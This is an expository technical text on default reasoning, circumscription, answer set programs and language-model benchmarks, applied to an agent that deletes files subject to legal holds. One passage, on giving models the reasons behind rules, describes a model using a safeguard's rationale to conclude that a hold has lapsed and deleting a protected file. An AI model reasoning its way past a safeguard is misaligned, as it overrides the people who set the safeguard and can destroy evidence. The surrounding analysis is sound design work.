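When a rule and its data source use different names for the same predicate, the type of negation in the rule affects how soon someone notices the error. Suppose the document system records hold status under "legal_hold", but the deletion rule checks "hold". If the rule requires ¬hold(X), the agent can't derive permission to delete anything, and somebody will probably notice on the first day. If the rule uses "not hold(X)", the agent can delete files that are under hold while appearing to work normally, and the error may go unnoticed until someone requests a deleted file.

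## Language models that read and write the rules

Many agents don't use a logic program. Their designers write the rules in ordinary sentences, often in a prompt, and a language model decides what to do based on them. For the file store, the prompt might state that the agent may normally delete temporary files, but not files under legal hold. The model reads the rules, as it does in the systems that translate policies into programs, but it also works out what follows from them, instead of leaving that to a solver.

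When a language model reads the rules from a prompt, no formal definition settles what follows from "normally". In circumscription, default logic and answer set programming, two people who disagree about a conclusion can calculate who is right. A language model's answer comes from patterns learned in training and can depend on things that a logic ignores, such as the order of the sentences. If the model concludes that it may delete f1, nobody can prove whether this follows from the prompt. It is also hard to tell an unintended conclusion from a reasoning mistake, because no semantics defines which conclusions are correct.

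People can test the model by counting how often it agrees with a logic or with experts' judgments. They can also reword a question to see whether the answer changes, add a fact that should defeat a conclusion to see whether the model withdraws it, or apply a rule the model has written to new cases. These tests only show how often the model behaves a certain way in the cases somebody thought to try.

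### Reading "birds fly" as "all birds fly"

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning. A typical question gave the model "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog", and asked whether one can reasonably infer that David has a tail. Each pattern had 20 such questions, and 20 more about invented kinds such as "zarpies", so that knowing about dogs wouldn't help. The answers to the two sets were closely correlated.

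The models date from 2023 and 2024 and include versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama. On the 15 kinds of question the researchers considered uncontroversial, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0%. Seven models scored above 90%, but ten did little or no better than guessing.

For eight patterns, Kirkpatrick and Sterken also asked whether the conclusion follows deductively, meaning that the premises guarantee it. The right answer is no, because "birds fly" allows exceptions. The table gives the average over all 28 models and uses birds in place of the various examples.

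| What the model knows besides "birds fly" | Correct on whether the default conclusion is reasonable | Correct that it is not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Tweety is a bird | 80.5% | 25.1% |
| Tweety doesn't fly (is she a bird?) | 80.3% | 34.5% |
| Tweety is a bird, plus an irrelevant fact about her | 75.8% | 31.2% |
| Tweety is a bird, plus an irrelevant rule | 73.0% | 30.1% |
| Tweety is a bird, and another bird may be an exception | 62.1% | 56.9% |
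| Tweety is a bird, another bird doesn't fly, plus an irrelevant fact | 60.6% | 55.0% |
| Tweety is a bird, and another bird doesn't fly | 59.2% | 61.2% |
| Tweety is a bird that doesn't fly | 87.0% | 90.2% |

In the simplest case, the models usually agreed that Tweety probably flies, but three times out of four they also said Tweety was guaranteed to fly, as if the rule were "all birds fly". Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that some models may answer "yes" to most questions, but that can't fully explain the results, because the models did much worse when asked whether Tweety probably flies when another bird doesn't, and "yes" was the right answer there too.

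Reading the rule as "all birds fly" would explain both results. One flightless bird refutes that rule, so it no longer supports any conclusion about Tweety. Gemini 1.5 Flash reasoned this way when told that hummingbirds drink nectar but that a hummingbird called Frank doesn't. It declined to infer that another hummingbird, Henry, does. An agent that read the deletion rule this way would be too confident about deleting f1 until someone mentioned an exception, and it might wrongly decide not to delete f1 once it learned of a hold on f2.

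The hummingbird answer came from a test of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model explains its reasoning step by step before answering. Among the 18 models that had scored above 75% without this prompting, it lowered accuracy by an average of 11.14 percentage points. Yi Chat 34B and two Llama 2 models lost between 33 and 42 points each, and the other 15 models lost about 5.6 on average. Four of the 18 improved, including one version of GPT-4o that gained 17 points. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the wrong answers of three models and found that some treated the rule as universal, others required a deductive proof, and others ended with a final answer that contradicted the model's own steps.

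Small changes in presentation also affected accuracy. On one pattern, Code Llama 13B went from 0% to about 80% when the premises came in reverse order. Accuracy on the Nixon diamond ranged from above 80% for the Claude models to below chance for one version of GPT-4 Turbo.

A model with a perfect score could still draw unintended conclusions, because the test itself includes a questionable default. One of its supposedly uncontroversial patterns is "sparrows are birds, birds fly, so sparrows fly". Reiter and Criscuolo's rules about dropouts have the same form, so a model that always followed the pattern would conclude that dropouts are employed.

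These scores may not hold for current models, and Kirkpatrick and Sterken recommended testing newer ones, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Withdrawing a conclusion when facts arrive

An agent learns facts one at a time and has to take back conclusions as it goes. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests language models on this with program-generated conversations. Each conversation opens with some default rules, such as "objects that are tools are generally made of titanium", and a question about an object with an invented name. The model then receives new facts one at a time and answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" after each. Some facts support the conclusion, some defeat it, and some are irrelevant.

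The program works out the right answers using a method based on a sceptical theory of inheritance that Horty and others published in 1990. The method follows the specificity principle and answers "unknown" when there is a tie. The main test has 900 conversations with 18,390 questions. A third of the conversations are about chains of default rules, and the rest are about properties that classes pass on to their subclasses.

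Sadhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, four Gemma 4 models, two Llama 3.1 models and Qwen3-32B. They ran Qwen3-32B with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. They focused on cases where the model had just answered "yes". If the next fact supported the conclusion, the model only had to repeat that answer, but if the fact defeated the conclusion, the model had to change it. The table shows results for the default-rule conversations.

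| Model | Correct after a supporting fact | Correct after a defeating fact | Ended on its first answer although the right answer had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 18.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 4.7% |

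Sadhu and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns confirmation bias, after the human tendency to accept evidence more readily when it fits one's beliefs. By their measure, this bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task.

The scoring probably exaggerates the problem. After a defeating fact, only "no" is scored as correct, but a model could reasonably answer "unknown". If a tool turns out not to be titanium, the rule that titanium things are heavy no longer gives a reason to think the tool is heavy, but it doesn't show that the tool is light either, as with McCarthy's ostriches. The instructions for the default-rule conversations did not explain the difference between "no" and "unknown".

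GPT-5-mini's results fit this explanation. It was right after only 20.3% of defeating facts, yet it almost never ended on its first answer when it should have changed, so it may well have been switching to "unknown". In the conversations about classes, the instructions specified that "no" means something blocks the property, and GPT-5-mini was right after 99.7% of defeating facts. GPT-5.1 also did better there, at 71.2%.

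For the file store, the last column matters more than the middle one. If an agent deletes only what it is sure it may delete, it will keep f1 if it changes its answer from "yes" to "unknown" when it learns of a hold, but will delete the file if it stays at "yes". GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B without thinking ended on an outdated answer in nearly half the cases where the right answer had changed.

Thinking greatly improved Qwen3-32B's performance, whereas chain-of-thought prompting harmed many older models, whose developers mostly had not trained them to reason at length. But Qwen3-32B is the only model that Sadhu and colleagues ran both with and without thinking, and all the models had to give one-word answers. An agent that is allowed to write out its reasoning between facts might do better or worse.

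In the default-rule conversations, models were also asked whether each fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of defeating facts as weakening, although its answers about the conclusion were mostly wrong. Sadhu and colleagues at first describe such models as recognising what a fact means without acting on it. But when they asked six models about the fact's effect before asking about the conclusion, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on the weakening facts fell from 97.0% to 26.4%. Much of the apparent understanding had come from answering the question about the conclusion first. The six did not include GPT-5-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, which had shown the largest mismatches between the two answers.

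Irrelevant facts also caused errors. In the easier conversations about branching classes, Llama 3.1 8B switched to a wrong answer after 36% of these irrelevant facts, while GPT-5.1 did so after less than 1%.

### Models that write the abnormality rule

In the tests described so far, the models applied rules that others had written. In *ABD*, Batzoglou (2026) had eleven models write the abnormality rule themselves. Each of the 600 problems has one default rule and several small worlds of about ten objects. Some objects break the default, so they must be abnormal. The model writes a single formula for *ab*, which defines the abnormal objects. The formula has to make the default true in every world and should mark as few objects as possible. A solver checks the formula and counts the exceptions.

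The problems treat missing facts in three ways. Suppose the default is that a temporary file has a backup unless it is abnormal. File f1 is a log with no backup. File f2 is an export, and the facts don't show whether it has one. The model's formula may refer to file types but not to backups.

- In 195 problems, whatever the facts don't list is false. f2 therefore has no backup, and the formula must cover both files.
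- In 243 problems, some facts are marked as unknown, and the formula passes if at least one way of filling them in makes the default true. If f2's backup is unknown, "logs are abnormal" is enough, because f2 may have one.
- In 162 problems, the formula must work however the unknown facts turn out. It has to cover f2, because f2 may not have a backup.

The first treatment is the closed-world assumption, which takes a missing fact to be false. It is cautious here because the missing fact would have been reassuring. In the file store, the missing fact is a hold, so the same assumption lets the agent delete f1.

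A formula can pass for the wrong reason, as one did in a closed-world problem with ten worlds. Batzoglou uses letters for the predicates, but with words in their place, the default could be that a folder has a copy on a working disk if it contains a temporary file and is not abnormal. Gemini 3 wrote that a folder is abnormal if it contains exactly one temporary file. This formula marked 30 folders as abnormal and was valid in all ten worlds, but it failed in three of five new ones, where some folders contained several temporary files.

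Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a folder is abnormal if it contains a temporary file. This rule marked 34 folders as abnormal, while a solver that could pick the abnormal folders one by one needed only 12. The rule worked in every new world, and Batzoglou calls it robust, but it could hardly fail, because it exempts every folder the default covers. An agent using it would never conclude that any folder has a copy.

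Some formulas held in new worlds without marking more objects than necessary. Opus 4.6 wrote one such formula for a problem where the formula had to work however the unknown facts turned out, and it held in all five new worlds.

The table gives results for eight of the models over all 600 problems. Excess exceptions are those beyond what the solver needed, counted only for formulas that passed. Length is the average number of symbols in those formulas. The last column shows the share of problems where the formula was valid in all the new worlds.

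| Model | Passed | Excess exceptions per world | Length | Passed in new worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 1.05 | 14.7 | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 1.30 | 12.3 | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9% | 1.55 | 10.8 | 80.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 1.51 | 11.0 | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 1.25 | 22.0 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 0.42 | 65.9 | 24.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.5% | 1.84 | 11.1 | 64.8% |
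| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 3.04 | 6.9 | 19.0% |

The other three were Grok 4, Gemini 3 and Hermes 4. Batzoglou ran the tests between January and March 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

GPT-5.4 came closest to the minimum number of exceptions, but its formulas were long and fitted to the particular worlds it had seen, and most of them failed in new ones. Across the models, formulas longer than the benchmark's reference formula held in new worlds 28% of the time, compared with 85% for the rest.

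Formulas that still worked usually marked too many exceptions. In the closed-world problems, and in those where the formula had to work for only one way of filling in the facts, they had about one more excess exception per world than before. Where the formula had to work for every way of filling in the facts, the excess hardly grew, but many formulas failed outright, and Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 99% to 49%. Its success rate fell almost as far, from 98% to 51%, in the problems that needed only one favourable case, although Batzoglou treats outright failure as characteristic of the strictest kind.

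The benchmark favors formulas with few exceptions, which suits a default used for prediction. But for the deletion rule, an unnecessary exception wastes disk space, while a missing one can destroy evidence. A designer choosing a model to write exceptions to that rule should first look at how its formulas perform on the new worlds, and then check that they didn't pass by switching the default off.

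### Giving the reasons behind a rule

The formulas that failed in new worlds fitted the examples but had no connection to why anything was an exception. Batzoglou's letters offered no such reason. Real rules usually have reasons, and designers can write them down. They might explain that the deletion rule exists because temporary files take up space and nobody needs them again, and that the hold rule exists because a court may ask for the files. A model could use these reasons to recognise an unlisted exception, such as an export that a lawyer needs for tomorrow's hearing. In the logics, somebody would have to add a rule for that case.

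Anthropic took this approach in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its general-access Claude models. An earlier version was a list of standalone principles. The new one mostly explains why Anthropic wants Claude to act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. For example, it asks Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, explaining that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

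Anthropic argues that rules can't anticipate every situation, and that a model that understands a rule's purpose can adapt when the rule doesn't fit. It also expects training on rigid rules to have side effects. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this didn't help the person, it might come to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot.

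These are arguments, and the constitution does not report an experiment comparing rules with and without reasons. The three benchmarks don't provide this comparison either. Kirkpatrick and Sterken's questions contain rules without reasons, and DERELAB uses invented names so that a model can't rely on background knowledge. A direct test would give a model the same rules and cases twice, once with the reasons and once without. It would need some cases in which the reason suggests an unlisted exception, and others in which the reason seems not to apply but the designers still want the rule followed.

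The second kind matters because a model can use the reason for a safeguard to argue that the safeguard doesn't apply. If it knows that holds exist for lawsuits, it might decide that an old lawsuit must be over and delete the file. A strict rule without an explanation gives the model no stated reason to argue from, at least if the model follows the rule.

Explaining the reasons for a rule to a model also can't supply a missing fact. If the order to preserve f1 is still in somebody's inbox, a model with a full explanation of why holds exist has no more information about f1 than a model without one. An explanation that covers the harm a mistake could do might make the model more likely to check with the legal department before deleting anything, but that would also need to be tested.

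## Restrictions and checks on the rule base

Designers who write an agent's rules in a formal logic can prove some things about them before the agent runs, which nobody can do for rules in a prompt. Theorems can guarantee that a rule base supports at least one set of conclusions, and sometimes exactly one. They can't guarantee that the designers intended those conclusions, because the rule base doesn't contain the designers' intentions.

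### When no minimal model exists

A rule base can be consistent and still have no minimal model. Suppose the company keeps every version of its files, and next(x) is the version after x. The designers add three sentences about holds:

- If a version is under hold, so is the next one. In symbols, hold(x) → hold(next(x)).
- Different versions have different next versions. In symbols, next(x) = next(y) → x = y.
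- Some version under hold does not come after another version under hold. In symbols, ∃x [hold(x) ∧ ∀y (hold(y) → next(y) ≠ x)].

Together these mean that a hold starts at some version and covers every later one, which is sensible for a document that people keep editing. The agent minimises *ab* and may vary *hold* and *may_delete*. In any model, if a hold that starts at version v is changed to start at next(v), all three sentences are still true, but v no longer has to be abnormal. Every model therefore has a smaller one, so none is minimal. The agent can then derive every permission, as it could with the disk that was certain to fail eventually.

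Etherington showed in *Reasoning with incomplete information* that this never happens to a consistent rule base without existential quantifiers, which are claims that something exists. The last of the three sentences contains one. The designers can remove the quantifier by naming the unknown version where the hold starts, for example v0, as Kautz did for the failing disk.

The guarantee also excludes Perlis's counterexample axioms, such as "there is a penguin", though most of them have minimal models. A finite store always has a minimal model, because a finite set of abnormal files can shrink only a finite number of times.

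Logicians have also tried restricting circumscription instead of the rule base. They proved that one restricted form, closed nonrecursive circumscription, never makes a consistent theory inconsistent. But *The importance of open and recursive circumscription* (Besnard, Mercer and Moinard, 1989) argues that this form is too weak, because for some important theories it misses conclusions that ordinary circumscription reaches without inconsistency.

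None of this helps if the minimal model is the wrong one, as the file store's model without holds can be.

### Stratified programs

For logic programs, a simple restriction on how designers write the rules guarantees a single answer set. A program is stratified if they can give every predicate a level number so that, in each rule:

- the predicate in the conclusion has at least as high a level as every predicate in the conditions, and
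- it has a strictly higher level than every predicate that comes after *not*.

In the file store program, *temporary*, *hold* and *ab* can have level 0 and *may_delete* level 1. The solver can then work out everything about *ab* before it reaches the rule that contains "not ab(X)", so it never has to guess. Gelfond and Lifschitz proved in 1988 that every stratified program has exactly one answer set. Their theorem covers programs made of facts and ordinary rules, without either-or conclusions or constraints.

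The condition is also easy to check. The check uses a graph with an arrow from each predicate in a rule's conditions to the predicate in its conclusion. The program is stratified if no loop in the graph contains an arrow that comes from a condition with *not*. By contrast, deciding whether an arbitrary program without variables has any answer set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large program.

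The backup rule fails the check:

may_delete(X) ← backup(X, Y), not may_delete(Y)

Here *may_delete* would have to be at a higher level than itself. The program has no answer set if three copies back each other up in a ring, and if two copies back each other up, it has two answer sets, each of which permits deleting a different copy.

But the same rule is harmless if the backups form a chain. Suppose A's backup is B, B's backup is C, and C has no backup. The agent may not delete C, so it may delete B, and therefore it may not delete A. The rule base therefore has only one answer set. A finer version of the check accepts the chain but still rejects the ring. It assigns levels to individual statements, such as may_delete(A), after the software has replaced the variables with names and discarded rules about backups that don't exist.

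Designers should not treat a single answer set as a sign that the agent is right. The file store program is stratified, so it has only one answer set, but that answer set permits the agent to delete f1 even when f1 is under a hold that nobody has entered.

Aiming for a single answer set can make things worse. The either-or version of the lawyer's warning about f1 and f2 gives two answer sets, and a sceptical agent spares both files only because the answer sets differ on which file to delete. Designers could restore a single answer set by removing the warning, but the agent would then delete both files.

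### Limiting the scope of assumptions

The scoped circumscription of Etherington and colleagues uses a predicate, *Scope*, that is true of the objects under consideration. It takes the ordinary formula and replaces "x is abnormal" with "x is abnormal and in scope":

A(P) ∧ ∀P′ [ ( A(P′) ∧ ∀x (E(P′, x) ∧ Scope′(x) → E(P, x) ∧ Scope(x)) ) → ∀x (E(P, x) ∧ Scope(x) → E(P′, x) ∧ Scope′(x)) ]

*Scope* belongs to the list P, so *Scope′* is an alternative reading of *Scope*. The agent minimizes exceptions within the scope but does not try to avoid them elsewhere.

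This solves the problem that the counterexample axiom caused for Tweety. The rule base now contains four sentences:

- Tweety is a bird.
- Some bird does not fly.
- Charlie is not Tweety.
- Tweety is in scope.

The agent minimises the things in scope that don't fly. As with ordinary circumscription, we guess a reading and substitute it into the formula. In this reading, everything is a bird, and Tweety is the only thing that flies and the only thing in scope. All four sentences are true, because Charlie can be the bird that doesn't fly. Nothing in scope is flightless in this reading, so the formula implies that everything in scope flies, including Tweety.

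Charlie is included only because, in a model where Tweety was the only individual, Tweety would have to be the flightless bird. The agent doesn't conclude that Charlie is flightless, or even a bird. Etherington and colleagues call Charlie a "scapebird" and note that any realistic rule base will mention plenty of other individuals.

The scope can also contain known exceptions. If Opus is in scope and is known not to fly, the agent can still assume that everything else in scope flies. The method fails if the rule base implies that the scope contains an exception without identifying it. Etherington and colleagues argue that using a default in that situation would be unreasonable anyway.

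They also proved that scoped circumscription is consistent whenever the rule base has a model in which the scope is finite, regardless of the existential claims in the rule base. This result applies to the file versions. If v7 is the only version in scope, the agent gains nothing by postponing a hold that starts after v7, so minimal models exist. In all of them, v7 is not under hold, so the agent concludes that it isn't, which may well be false.

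### Scope and the lawyer's warning

Suppose f1 and f2 are the only files, and the lawyer has warned that at least one of them is under hold. With ordinary circumscription and *hold* varied, the agent could delete neither. With scoped circumscription, the result depends on what is in scope:

| Files in scope | Files the agent may delete |
|---|---|
| f1 | f1 |
| f2 | f2 |
| f1 and f2 | neither |

If only f1 is in scope, the agent assumes that the hold is on f2, which restores the permission to delete f1. Limiting the scope restored the conclusion that Tweety flies in the same way, but here the lack of permission was protecting the files. An agent that considers one file at a time and doesn't carry its earlier assumptions forward will delete both.

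Etherington and colleagues concede that using a scope generally makes each conclusion riskier. They think the added risk is acceptable if the scope is small compared with the class that the default is about, though they don't say how small. In their lottery example, which uses default logic, one of 10,000 tickets will win and a shop is selling 76 of them. Without a scope there are 10,000 extensions, one for each possible winner. With the shop's tickets as the scope there is a single extension, in which none of the 76 wins, and it doesn't determine which of the other tickets does.

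If every ticket has the same chance, the agent is wrong about the 76 tickets only 0.76% of the time, which is good enough for deciding whether to buy a ticket. Suppose instead that the tickets are files, one of them is under hold, and the agent is to delete them all in batches of 76. If it forgets its earlier assumptions after each batch, it is certain to delete the protected file. If it remembers them, it stops at the last 44 files, because it has assumed that none of the others was under hold. By then there is a 99.56% chance that it has deleted the protected file.

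*Nonmonotonicity and the Scope of Reasoning* (1991), the journal version of the paper, describes the method as relatively tolerant of imprecise choices of scope. That may be true of predictions about birds, but in the table above, adding one file to the scope removes a permission. Designers could require the agent to include all the files covered by a warning in the same scope. This restores the protection, but if the warning covers the whole store, the agent again can't delete anything.

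An agent can also limit its scope to certain aspects of an object. Poole's agent could no longer conclude that Tweety flies once every kind of bird was exceptional in some way. Etherington and colleagues show that if only flying is in scope, the agent concludes that the bird flies and is not a penguin, and leaves open whether it builds a nest. The same restriction would restore the permission to delete f1 when every kind of temporary file is exceptional, but the agent would have to assume that f1 is not an evidence copy.

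### Detecting a second extension

Poole suggested that designers could treat some conflicts as mistakes in the rule base. This depends on reading defaults as conventions about communication, as in McCarthy's bird cage example. If a rule base has two extensions, they contradict each other, so at least one is false. Somebody has then either entered a false fact or failed to mention an exception.

To find such mistakes, Poole proposed two tests for Theorist, which treats defaults as assumptions. An explanation of a statement is a set of assumptions that is consistent with the facts and, together with them, implies the statement. If the rule base has one extension so far, the tests are:

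- **For a new default:** look for a case in which the agent can explain, but not prove, that the default is false. If there is one, the default creates a second extension.
- **For a new fact:** look for an explanation of the fact's negation that uses more than one assumption, and in which no single assumption would be enough. If there is one, the fact creates a second extension.

Suppose the file store has a default that the agent may delete temporary files and a strict rule that it may not delete files under hold. The file f1 is temporary and has a case number in its name. A designer now adds the default that files with case numbers are under hold. If the agent assumes that the deletion default applies to f1, it follows that f1 is not under hold, so the agent can explain why the new default fails for f1. It can't prove that the new default fails for f1, so the test reports a conflict.

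The test for facts distinguishes a recorded hold from the lawyer's warning. If a clerk enters "f1 is under hold", explaining its negation takes only one assumption, that the deletion default applies to f1. The new fact overrides that assumption, so there is no conflict. If the designer enters the lawyer's warning, "f1 or f2 is under hold", the negation is that neither file is under hold. Explaining this takes two assumptions, one for each file, and neither is enough alone, so the test reports a conflict.

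When a test finds a conflict, the system can ask the designer to cancel one of the defaults. This works for the case number, because the designer can decide that the deletion default doesn't apply to such files. But it is dangerous for the warning, because the designer doesn't know which file is the exception. If the designer cancels the deletion default only for f1, the agent assumes that f2 is not under hold and may delete it, so the designer has to cancel the default for both.

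No algorithm can complete these tests for every rule base, because they require showing that something can't be proved, which is undecidable in general. Poole suggested running them in the background at low priority. He compared this to how people may not realise immediately, or ever, that someone has misled them. For an agent that deletes files, a late warning may be useless. But if the rule base has a finite list of files and no functions, the tests always finish, though perhaps slowly. Designers can then require them to finish before a new rule takes effect.

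Neither test detects a hold that nobody entered. Both also miss chains such as the dropout rules, as does the tool that Reiter and Criscuolo proposed.

### Checking a policy written in AOPL

AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, makes several kinds of fault easier to find. Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo designed it for agents that act in a changing environment. A policy can state that an action is permitted or not permitted, or that the agent must do it or must refrain from it. Each rule is either strict or a default with a label, and designers can rank one default above another. Part of the file store's policy might be:

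- d1(X): **normally** permitted(delete(X)) **if** temporary(X)
- d2(X): **normally** ¬permitted(delete(X)) **if** case_number(X)
- ¬permitted(delete(X)) **if** hold(X)

Software translates the policy into an answer set program. A strict rule becomes an ordinary program rule, while the two defaults become:

- permitted(delete(X)) ← temporary(X), not ab(d1(X)), not ¬permitted(delete(X))
- ¬permitted(delete(X)) ← case_number(X), not ab(d2(X)), not permitted(delete(X))

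Each default does not apply if the program derives the opposite conclusion. If f1 is temporary, has a case number and is not under hold, each default can block the other, so there are two answer sets. The designers can add prefer(d2(X), d1(X)), which the software translates as ab(d1(X)) ← case_number(X). That rule disables the deletion default for f1 and leaves a single answer set, in which deleting f1 is not permitted.

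Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, gave a method for finding policies that are inconsistent, ambiguous or silent about an action in a given state. Applied to the file store before the designers add the preference, the method would give these results:

| Temporary | Case number | Under hold | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | permitted |
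| yes | yes | no | ambiguous |
| no | yes | no | not permitted |
| no | no | no | the policy is silent |
| yes or no | yes or no | yes | not permitted |

None of these states is inconsistent, because inconsistency would require strict rules with opposite conclusions. In an example Inclezan takes from Gelfond and Lobo, a military officer may not command a mission they authorised, but a colonel may. If both rules are strict, they contradict each other for a colonel who authorised the mission. Gelfond and Lobo made both rules defaults and gave priority to the one about colonels. Inclezan objects that this leaves the decision to whoever encodes the policy, who may know less about the subject than the policy's author.

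Her method instead shows the author which sentences conflict and which facts cause the conflict. It labels every rule and links the label to the original English sentence. It also treats "permitted" and "not permitted" as ordinary terms that the program can list side by side, so a contradiction doesn't eliminate the answer set, and further rules can search that set for the conflicting pair. If the policy leads to no conclusion about an action, the method shows either that no rule mentions the action or which unmet conditions kept each rule from applying.

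It also compares permissions with obligations. Suppose a storage rule obliges the agent to delete every temporary file after 30 days, and one such file is under hold. The agent must then do something it is not permitted to do. Inclezan puts this conflict in the most urgent of three categories. The next category is for actions that the agent is permitted to do but must refrain from, and the least urgent is for actions that the agent must do but that the permissions don't cover.

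The method assumes that each state is complete, so f1 is either under hold or not. The policy passes the check for held files because it forbids deleting them. When the agent runs, however, it may be in a state in the bottom row while its records describe one in the top row. Inclezan left handling incomplete information about the state to future work.

### Silent and ambiguous policies

An agent's controller has to decide what the agent does when no policy rule covers an action. In *A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Inclezan, Harders and Tummala let the controller choose. A "paranoid" agent takes only actions that the policy explicitly permits, while a "cautious" one prefers those but may also take actions that no rule mentions. In one example, an agent can reach a room in two moves that no rule mentions or in four that the policy explicitly permits,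 and the paranoid agent takes the longer route.

The file store agent is paranoid in this sense because it deletes only files that it has derived permission to delete. The drawback is that it never uses a permission that the policy's author intended but forgot to write down.

Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, consider only policies with exactly one answer set in every state. They regard an ambiguous policy as a likely sign of a design flaw and leave such policies for later work. This fits the two unranked defaults about f1, since the designers hadn't decided which should win. But the two answer sets that come from the lawyer's warning don't reflect a flaw in the rules. They differ because nobody knows which file is under hold.

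### A repaired rule base for the file store

The program below is one way to repair the file store. It uses strong negation, and *ab* now takes an aspect as well as a file.

1. may_delete(X) ← temporary(X), ¬hold(X), not ab(deletion, X)
2. ¬hold(X) ← reviewed(X), not hold(X), not suspected(X)
3. suspected(X) ← case_number(X)
4. suspected(X) ← warning(X)
5. ¬may_delete(X) ← hold(X)
6. scans(X) ← temporary(X), not ab(scanning, X)

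The fact reviewed(X) means the legal department has looked at file X and entered any hold it knows of. The fact warning(X) means somebody's warning could be about X, so a warning about either f1 or f2 becomes two facts, warning(f1) and warning(f2). The department can also enter ¬hold(X) directly for a file it has checked individually.

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1 | the agent deleting a file merely because nobody has entered a hold |
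| 2 | the agent standing idle until somebody enters a negative fact for every file |
| 3 | the deletion rule counting as evidence against a hold on a file with a case number |
| 4 | the agent deleting both files when one of them is under hold |
| 5 | another team's rule permitting the deletion of a file under hold without anyone noticing |
| 6 | a hold exempting a file from virus scanning |

The program is stratified when ¬hold and ¬may_delete are treated as predicates separate from hold and may_delete. It therefore has exactly one answer set, unless someone enters facts that contradict each other.

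Rule 4 also fixes a fault that the warning had under circumscription, where recording a hold on one file could remove the protection of the others. Under Rule 4, each candidate remains under suspicion until the legal department clears it. If the warning covers the whole store, the department must clear every file that the company wants to delete.

Splitting the warning into separate facts does lose some information. If the department clears f2, it follows from the original warning that f1 is under hold, but the agent will only say that it doesn't know. If the department clears both files by mistake, nothing in the program contradicts it, and the agent may delete both. The designers can catch this mistake with a constraint:

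← ¬hold(f1), ¬hold(f2)

If both files are cleared, the program now has no answer set, and somebody has to find out why. The designers give up the guarantee that an answer set always exists, but in this case they want the program to stop.

The repaired program still relies on what people enter. Rules 1 and 2 don't protect a reviewed file from a mismatched field name, or from a hold that arrives after the review and nobody has entered yet.

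## Conditions on the agent's deployment

The repaired program treats the legal department's silence about a reviewed file as evidence that the file is not under hold. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the department has agreed to report and how quickly it does so, neither of which is in the program.

### Seven uses of a default

In the *Applications* paper, McCarthy listed seven uses of nonmonotonic reasoning. Six of them could be behind the assumption that f1 is not under hold:

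| Use | What it means for f1 |
|---|---|
| Communication convention | The legal department has agreed to mention every hold, and it hasn't mentioned one on f1. |
| Database convention | The table of holds is complete, and f1 is not in it. |
| Conjecture | Holds are rare, so f1 probably isn't under one. |
| Policy | No file is under hold until the department decides that it is. |
| Substitute for probabilities | Nobody has the figures, so the agent treats the chance of a hold as negligible. |
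| Reasoning about one's own knowledge | If f1 were under hold, the agent would know. |

(The seventh covers open-ended common sense laws, such as "a hungry person will eat unless something prevents it.") McCarthy's example of a policy is that a meeting will be on Wednesday unless somebody explicitly decides otherwise.

The deletion rule could look the same in all six cases, but it would fail in different ways. A convention, like the one about bird cages, can work even when exceptions are common. Nine files in ten could be under hold, and the agent would make no mistakes as long as the department reported every hold. A conjecture is wrong whenever the case is an exception, and nobody has promised to report exceptions. If one file in a thousand is under hold, an agent that relies on conjecture to clear a store of a million files will delete about a thousand that the company had to keep.

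Under a policy, the assumption can't be false, because the department's decision creates the hold. That may suit a company's own retention rules, but not a court order that applies whether or not anybody has entered it.

### When the convention breaks

Silence means "no exception" only if the people who supply the facts know about this convention and can follow it. A customer who orders a bird cage can follow it because they know whether the bird is a penguin, but a legal department may know that a lawsuit concerns some of the company's files without knowing which ones.

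Poole treats several extensions as a sign that someone broke a convention, which is a strict standard in such cases. If "people are innocent" is a convention, anyone who tells the agent that somebody is guilty must also say who. By that standard, the lawyer who warned that f1 or f2 is under hold broke the convention, despite reporting everything they knew. A clerk who forgets to enter a hold on f1 breaks it too, but the rule base still has only one extension, so nothing reveals the mistake. Poole adds that several extensions don't indicate a broken convention if the default means "typically".

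In *What's in a Default?*, Delgrande considers five readings of "birds fly", including "most birds fly" and "a bird flies if it is consistent to assume so", and settles on "birds normally fly". He points out that "birds fly" would still be true if somebody held down every bird in the world. A default of this kind can therefore be true while most of the individuals the agent encounters are exceptions. For example, "temporary files are normally disposable" might remain true when a lawsuit puts nearly all of them on legal hold.

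Delgrande also distinguishes a default about a class from a conclusion about an individual, and thinks confusing them causes trouble. An agent that used circumscription and knew nothing about the birds of Madagascar would conclude that they all fly. In another of his examples, people who get a raise are normally happy, people who break a leg normally aren't, and Chris gets a raise. An agent using circumscription would conclude that Chris did not break a leg. Delgrande takes this as decisive evidence that agents shouldn't use defaults backwards, from a conclusion to the absence of an exception.

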